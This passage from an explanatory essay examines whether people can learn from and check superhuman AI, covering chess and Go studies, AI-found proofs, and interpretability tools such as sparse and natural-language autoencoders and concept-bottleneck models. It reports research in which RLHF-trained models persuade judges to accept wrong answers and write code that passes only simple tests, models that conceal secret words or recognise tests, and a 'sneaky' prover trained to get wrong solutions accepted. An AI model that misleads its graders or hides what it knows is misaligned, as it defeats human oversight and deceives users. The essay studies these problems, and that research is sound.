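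2. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose after searching ahead with sequences that it rejected. They then calculated a direction v in the network's activity that used few neurons and gave the chosen sequence a higher score at every step, so that v · z⁺ > v · z⁻. Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the chosen sequence and z⁻ its activity in a rejected one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Each direction was a candidate concept.
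3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions and took a test on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether the concept was new to people by trying to reconstruct v from the patterns of activity that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and again from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

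Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the survival rate doesn't estimate how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The researchers also found that, in one late layer, AlphaZero's games used 8,269 independent directions and human games used 7,857, about 5% fewer. If the two sets of directions mostly overlap, human games cover most of what that layer represents, although counting directions is a crude way to count ideas.

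The pupils in the final stage were four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
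| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a way that players found surprising. One grandmaster described a plan from the same concept as useful but "not natural".

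Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, luck alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

It is less clear why the scores rose. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, and no comparison group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's continuations for those concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They could separate the two explanations by teaching half the players one set of concepts and testing them on another. Unless the gains came entirely from that prompting, the study shows that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's ideas. It can't show what proportion they can learn,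 because the researchers chose ideas that a weaker network had learned, and their pupils were among the best players in the world. Even these players missed more than half of the new puzzles.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go comes from a much larger sample and covers several years in which people could learn. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. AlphaGo had calculated that a human player would make that move only one time in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

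Free programs of similar design appeared in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, reports that the quality of Go players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. Decision quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

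Players might have improved for some other reason, so the review also describes a natural experiment. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while similar players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although military service may have left the army players with less time to practise.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After strong AI arrived, better decisions were associated with more moves that nobody had played before. Players who only memorised the programs' favourite sequences would also play some new moves at first, so novelty alone doesn't prove that they understood the ideas. A better test would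 be how well they play after an opponent leaves the memorised sequence.

AI is still much stronger than human players at Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

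A system may outperform people without using any ideas that are new to them. Schut and colleagues list three ways for a system to outperform people: through raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people don't have. A program that wins by examining thousands of positions before each move could be unbeatable even if it used only familiar ideas. A person with enough time could follow each of its arguments, but she couldn't repeat the calculation during a game.

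### Which discoveries spread among people

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) included the comparison groups that the chess study lacked. They paid 1,155 people to move through networks of linked nodes, where each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because they led to links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, whereas a machine player found the strategy in less than five minutes of training.

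The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. From the second generation on, each player saw the scores of several players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying alone. Every network was different, so players had to learn a general strategy.

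Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people learned it in every later generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, it spread to people at first but then died out. About 30% to 50% of players in the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing, which means many of them were not just copying moves.

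People can therefore easily learn an idea that they would almost never have found themselves. Brinkmann and colleagues designed their task to make this likely. They argue that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. "Accept losses early" is easy to pass on because it fits in one sentence. They contrast this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which outperforms people but has not yet given biologists new intuitions. This is evidence of a gap between what the system can do and what people have learned from it, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent, since chess players also needed a special method to extract AlphaZero's ideas.

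### Checking a proof and understanding it

In mathematics, a person can now be certain that a result is true without following the reasoning. Lean, a proof checker, checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, a reader only has to trust Lean's core program and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

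Checking a proof may not show a reader why the result is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The proof checker Lean can confirm this from the fact that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A reader who checks the same algebra may still not see why odd numbers make squares. But if she pictures an n-by-n square of dots, she can see that an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots turns it into the next larger square. She can also use the picture to find new results. Adding a layer to three adjacent faces of an n-by-n-by-n cube takes 3n² + 3n + 1 dots, so the numbers 1, 7, 19 and so on must add up to cubes.

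One test of whether people understand an AI proof is whether they can improve or extend it. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a case from May. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. An internal OpenAI model refuted this. It used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10^−38.

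Shortly afterwards, the mathematician Will Sawin improved the construction to about n^1.014 pairs. Ignoring constants, the OpenAI model's version needs about 2^(10^38) points, a number with some 3 × 10^37 digits, to produce twice as many pairs as points. Sawin's version needs about 3 × 10^21 points. Aaronson reports that someone has since claimed an exponent of 1.034, while the best known upper limit is 4/3.

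Sawin could hardly have made this improvement without understanding how the construction worked, so at least one person followed the AI's idea quickly. But the problem was famous, which gave experts a strong reason to study the solution, and the model used mathematics that some of them already knew. People might take much longer to understand a proof that relies on a long chain of unfamiliar lemmas, or one that settles a question few people care about.

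Mathematicians have begun to plan for this. Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) reports that 32 of them met at Harvard in October to discuss research in the age of AI. One working group dealt with formalization, the translation of proofs into a language that a checker can read, and another with how mathematicians evaluate, produce and share research. A checker can help establish what is true, but somebody still has to decide which correct proofs are worth explaining.

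### When training rewards approval

Lean can't check an essay or a summary of a long document, so developers often rely on people's judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their grades, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the second. The first model may learn to give answers that look right to people even when they're wrong.

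Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The judges saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

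Training made the judges approve more answers but barely increased the number that were correct. It also made wrong answers harder to spot:

| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a grader trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general grader | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
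| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the researchers had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests. One of its programs passed every test that the human judge wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's version.

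While trying to build on this work, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems with its setup. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the automatic graders never saw the passages. When the three researchers supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

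The missing text matters because a model that can't see the passage can only improve its arguments. Suppose a grader approves 90% of correct answers, 70% of wrong answers with a persuasive argument, and 40% of wrong answers with a poor one. Making the poor argument persuasive raises a wrong answer's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, but correcting the answer raises it by 50. Training will favour correct answers if the model can find them and the grader can recognise them.

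The critics' own results complicate this explanation. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. They also tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, so their corrected model might still make more convincing mistakes. Even then, people might be better off. If judges still accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the wrong answers they accepted would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%.

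Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the passages from the grader trained for the task because real judges don't have time to check long documents. They still believe the study illustrates unintended deception. Their human results do show that people accept more errors from models trained under these conditions, but the results are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer.

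The programming result is harder to dismiss. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk, and note that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

### When output outpaces readers

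The experiments in chess and Go suggest that people can close part of the gap if they get good examples, time to study and a reliable way to check their progress. Each of these is easier to provide for one idea than for many. Suppose the specialists in some branch of mathematics can work through five major proofs a month, and AI systems produce eight. After a year, 36 proofs are waiting. If better explanations double the specialists' speed, they can clear the backlog in 18 months. But if the AI systems then double their output to 16 a month, the backlog grows again by six a month, even though people could learn to follow every proof in it.

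The same arithmetic applies to software. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each program can judge 48 in an eight-hour day. If AI agents write 480 programs, she can leave 90% of them unread or spend one minute on each. Spending one minute on each makes her more dependent on the quick tests that the trained model in Wen and colleagues' study learned to pass. Developers can reduce the time she needs by training models to write solutions that are easier to check, but she will still fall behind if output grows faster than her reading speed.

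A backlog also makes later work harder to follow. When a new proof depends on three that nobody has understood, a mathematician has to work through all four. If she skips the first three, she can still use Lean to confirm that the new theorem is true, but she won't be able to explain why.

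## Making a model's internals readable, and what it costs

A person who can't keep up with everything a model writes might want to inspect how it works instead, but an ordinary network's weights are little help. Some researchers therefore build tools that translate the network's activity into terms people can understand, while others train networks that are easier to read in the first place. The tools don't make the model that customers use any worse, but their translations may be inaccurate. Networks built to be readable can offer more dependable explanations, but they need more computing power or score lower on tests.

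### Splitting activity into features

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Because of superposition, the same numbers carry many features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder has one direction for each entry, and adds up the directions of the active entries to produce a copy of the activation, x̂. Training minimises

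loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is λ times the sum of the entries in z, so an entry stays above zero only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh this penalty. Researchers then look at the text that activates each entry and try to work out what feature it stands for.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength 3, its direction has length 1, and λ is 1. The loss is then (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5 rather than 3. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and instead kept only the k largest entries. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries this way on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

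To find out how much an autoencoder's copy of a GPT-4 activation left out, researchers replaced the real activation with the copy and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the copy with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Setting it to zero is so destructive that even a poor copy scores well.

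The 10% figure measures how incomplete the explanation is. It doesn't affect users, because nobody has to deploy the damaged version. But even a person who understood all 16 million entries would have an account of a much weaker model than GPT-4, and the missing part could include whatever she was looking for. The figure is from 2024 and covers one layer of one model, so it is weak evidence of how good such tools can be now.

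Gao and colleagues also found that, with k fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error. This gives the erosion claim some support, because a stronger model has more features for a reader to learn. But they compared models of different sizes, so the finding doesn't show how further tuning affects a single model.

Naming the features also introduces errors. One feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave a high score to the explanation that it responds to "stop", even though the feature is inactive in many sentences containing that word. Madsen and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They cite research in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different features, and in which random autoencoders matched trained ones on some tests. If so, the list of features may depend a good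 deal on the autoencoder that produced it.

### Descriptions in plain words

Newer tools avoid the naming step by using a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Some of these models, called activation oracles, answer questions about an activation. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as what hidden instructions the other model was given, but can't be sure the oracles also work when nobody knows the answer.

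Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. Their tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning gives the verbalizer

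reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation, while the reconstructor learns to make R(z) as close to h as possible. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their tools for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even in English, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries Claude had written of the text up to each point, which alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance. They also penalised drift in the verbalizer's wording, much as developers do with reasoning models.

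The descriptions have already helped find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before any Russian appeared, and described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

Anthropic also uses the tool to look for signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test without stating this in its output. Nobody can check these signs directly, so the researchers checked whether they varied as expected. They appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

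Other researchers have tested the method on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the tool describe the difference. These descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The tool also detected models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. It did so better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods.

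Reading a model this way doesn't affect its performance, but it does take extra computing power. Developers have to train two more networks, one as large as the model and one somewhat smaller, and then generate a description for every activation they want to read. At 150 tokens per description, describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 1.5 million tokens. In practice, an auditor will read only a sample of the activations and may miss an important one.

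### Are the descriptions true?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that, with the new tools, a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is correct about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf number is enough to find a book but doesn't tell anyone what the book is about.

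*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers built two tools for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was representing, and the second from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first tool explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, yet 99.3% of the second tool's claims were still implausible given the text the model had been reading. Reinforcement learning also cut the first tool's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

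A few true words may account for most of the explained variance. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A tool that the researchers trained only on the closing paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, still explained 67% of the variance. The false details may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can decode.

Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably better. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of its claims about themes were judged true, along with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. It explained only 61% of the variance, less than the Qwen tools, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't reliably indicate a more truthful tool. Because nobody knows what the activation contains, the judge compares each claim with the text instead,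 and a claim can be true of the text without describing anything in the activation.

Another way to test a description is to give it to a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores from the two kinds of reconstructor. If the one trained with the verbalizer scores 0.7 and an independent one scores 0.4, much of the information depends on wording conventions that developed during their joint training, which a human reader doesn't know either. The paper's remedy is to train the model itself so that its activations are easier to decode. That again risks reducing performance, which the paper measures as the model's extra loss on new text compared with a control.

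The most convincing test used an edited description to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, so the description captured at best part of the plan.

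A fourth approach looks for knowledge that the model doesn't report. One test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers who each have one of nine native languages, and checks whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal the writer's native language. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 phrasings, because the descriptions add little if the model would have answered anyway.

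Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred across neighbouring tokens, and they confirmed their main findings with other methods. The Russian case shows the tool at its best, because the team got an idea from the descriptions and then confirmed it in the faulty training data, which anyone could read.

### Training with few connections

OpenAI has also tried simplifying the network itself. To train a weight-sparse model, Gao and colleagues start with a dense network, in which nearly every weight is in use. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

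To find the circuit for a task, the researchers put a switch on every node, meaning a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over ordinary text. A second round of training adjusted the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full network badly damaged its performance on the task, which showed that the network relied on them.

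The circuit that closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to locate the mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

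The two neurons and the two channels of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, but we don't need to understand those to explain this task. By contrast, the six main channels in the circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task to work from.

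What researchers learn from a sparse model can carry over to an ordinary, dense one. The very long lists that caused mistakes in the bracket-counting model also caused them in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

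The work also provides a little direct evidence for the erosion claim. Training the sparse models on more text improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Gao and colleagues mention this only briefly, and the models were small and unusual. Still, this is the right kind of comparison to test the claim, because only the amount of training changes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones, partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. When the useful weights are scattered, most of those multiplications are by zero. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think fundamental hardware limits will prevent sparse models of this type from ever matching the efficiency of dense ones. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

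They therefore propose using sparse models to study frontier systems, not to replace them. They suggest building a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn what kinds of circuits to look for in larger networks. Researchers could also bridge a frontier model to a sparse one for a single important behaviour, such as deception, which would need far less computing power than explaining everything the model does.

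A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. In a dense network, the same weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each. In the sparse models it tested, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. If this holds up, researchers could study a sparse network without first choosing a task, a requirement that is one of the main complaints about circuits.

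### Structure that moves out of sight

A change that makes one part of a network readable may push the confusing structure into another part. Elhage and colleagues, who built the toy networks that showed superposition, encountered this problem in *Softmax linear units* (2022), an early attempt to design a more interpretable language model. Gao and colleagues count that paper among the forerunners of their own work.

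A softmax linear unit makes the neurons in a layer compete by multiplying each neuron's value x by eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over all the neurons. If four neurons have the values 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first output is about 4.7 and the others are about 0.02. If all four have the value 2, each output is 0.5. A concept with its own neuron therefore keeps almost all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of it.

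More neurons in these models had a clear meaning, but the models predicted text less well. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size, but rescaling also amplifies faint signals. They suspected that the network was using this amplification to pass features through in superposition, as weak activity spread over many neurons. Someone who looked only at what made each neuron respond strongly would have found the network clearer and might have missed those features.

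### Concepts built into Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters first released in February 2026. The model builds on the concept bottleneck, a design for classifiers. For example, a bottleneck model for knee X-rays first estimates features that doctors recognise, such as the space in the joint, and then grades the disease from those estimates. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes.

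A language model needs many more concepts than an X-ray classifier. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes like sports to narrow technical topics and tones of voice. A second model then labelled the training text with these concepts. In a blind test, people saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

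Steerling's concept module sits between the main network and the final step that gives every possible token a score. It splits the network's last activation, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score for a token y splits in the same way:

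score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

where W(y) is the list of weights for that token. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 6.0, of which 3.5 comes from named concepts, 1.9 from unnamed ones and 0.6 from the remainder. If "football" supplies 2.8 of the 3.5, removing its term lowers the score to exactly 3.2.

The split is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random directions. The explanation is informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about a remainder that carries most of the information, and they added several terms to the training loss to prevent this.

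They also tried removing the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but the model's abilities declined enough that they kept the remainder. This is the clearest case in their experiments of legibility reducing capability, and the final model avoids that loss by leaving part of each prediction unexplained.

### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues used their scaling experiment to measure how the module as a whole affects performance, comparing models with and without it. Some were ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and others were diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in blanks within a block of text. At each of four computing budgets, the researchers trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss.

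Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models scale. Their fitted curves are more favourable. For ordinary models, the loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.060 without the module and compute^−0.070 with it, which would mean the module makes models improve faster as compute grows. They are sceptical of that reading because the module has to hold the same number of concepts however small the model is. In a model with a main network of 10 million parameters, it makes up about 89% of the parameters. The smallest models therefore start out unusually bad and have more room to improve.

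The fits are also odd because they put the loss that no amount of scaling could remove at 1.857 without the module and 1.193 with it, although a list of concepts can't make the text itself more predictable. The experiment showed no sign of a growing penalty, which is encouraging, but it can't establish precisely how large the penalty would be for a very large model.

At 8 billion parameters the module's share falls to about 4%, and Madsen and colleagues expect less than 1% at frontier scale. The share falls because doubling a network's width roughly doubles the size of the module but quadruples the size of each ordinary layer. It keeps falling this way only if the number of concepts stays the same, but Guide Labs hopes to go from just over a hundred thousand, including the unnamed ones, to millions. With thirty times as many concepts, the module would need roughly 10 billion parameters at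 Steerling's current width, more than the rest of the model.

The comparison with other companies' models looks worse. These are average scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six, partly different ones after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
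| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling trails the average of these five peers by about 6 points before instruction tuning and by about 12 afterwards. Differences other than the module may explain this gap. The peers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Guide Labs found that its own training data contained too little mathematics and code. Guide Labs also hid so much of the text during part of the training that the model forgot some of what it had learned. Training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would show how much of the gap the module causes.

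### Does Steerling get easier to read as it grows?

In the scaling experiment, all four measures of legibility improved with computing power, the opposite of what the erosion claim predicts. Three of these are how accurately the module detects the named concepts, how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap, and how much of each score comes from concepts instead of the remainder. Training directly targets all three, so it is unsurprising that more training improves them.

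The third measure also counts unnamed concepts the same as named ones, so a model that used only unnamed concepts could score 100%. Steerling's share was 88% before instruction tuning. For each prediction, Steerling uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones, so up to four-fifths of the items in an explanation may have no label chosen in advance. Researchers can try to name them afterwards, but this raises the same difficulties as naming an autoencoder's features.

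The fourth measure is better evidence. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept favours most. This rating improved in the scaling experiment even though no term in the loss directly rewarded it. However, Steerling itself later had special training that pushed its concepts towards their most typical words, so its final rating of 3.81 is less independent.

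Scores within Steerling's main training run are less encouraging than the comparison across sizes. The rating for matching names peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and ended at 3.73. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs blames its training schedule, which hid more and more of the text while giving the model less help with the concept labels. A correction reduced the overlap score from 1.91 to 1.55, but instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86, even though the loss still penalized overlap. So more training made the same model less legible on this measure, as the erosion claim predicts.

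Researchers can also test a concept by strengthening it and reading what the model writes. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts that Guide Labs tried never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the network towards them. Special training improved the results without reducing benchmark scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Prompting the model for the concept before this special training had produced better writing, at 1.59, but with less of the concept in it.

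A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this problem "concept leakage" and consider it the most fundamental weakness of models that learn from labelled concepts. A concept named "sports", for example, might also encode a person's gender. The split would still show correctly how much the concept added to a score, but a reader would misunderstand why. Sinha and Zhang also describe image models that kept detecting a concept after researchers had covered the part of the picture that showed it. Steerling's developers tried to limit leakage by often replacing the model's concept estimates with the correct labels during training. They phased this out before training ended, because the labels aren't available when people use the model.

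None of the four measures tests whether people can predict what Steerling will do, and the module explains only the last step of the model's computation. The network beneath it, which has about 96% of the parameters, is as hard to read as any other, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. If the bank used such a model and told the applicant that a concept called "financial risk" had led to her refusal, she still wouldn't know whether her debts or her postcode had activated it. Steerling can also estimate which words in its input mattered most, which might point to the postcode. But it calculates this by following small changes back through the opaque layers, so the bank would have to check the estimate by changing her file and running the model again.

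## Keeping answers and reasoning readable, and what it costs

A user who only wants to know whether a model's answer is right can check the written solution and ignore the network that produced it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that people can check quickly. They use "legibility" to mean only this, so a clear, valid solution counts even if the model found the answer in some other way.

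### Rewarding correct answers alone

The researchers started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family already trained on mathematics, including human-written proofs. They gave it grade-school problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible.

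Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They reliably judged solutions that the model produced at the start of training, but were slower and less accurate on later ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

This is some of the best evidence that training for performance erodes legibility, because people took the same test at successive stages of one model's training. The 45-second time limit makes it less conclusive. A long solution is hard to judge that quickly even if every line is clear, so length alone may explain part of the decline.

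### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to raise accuracy without losing legibility. They used a small model, the verifier, to score how likely a solution is to be correct. A much larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to get wrong solutions accepted. Each round has three steps:

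1. The verifier trains on solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains against this verifier with reinforcement learning, on a separate set of problems.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

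The prover's reward for a solution depends on how the verifier's score for it compares with the average for solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if it fits the prover's role, and minus that difference if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, they get 1.5 and −0.5, and the other two get −1 each.

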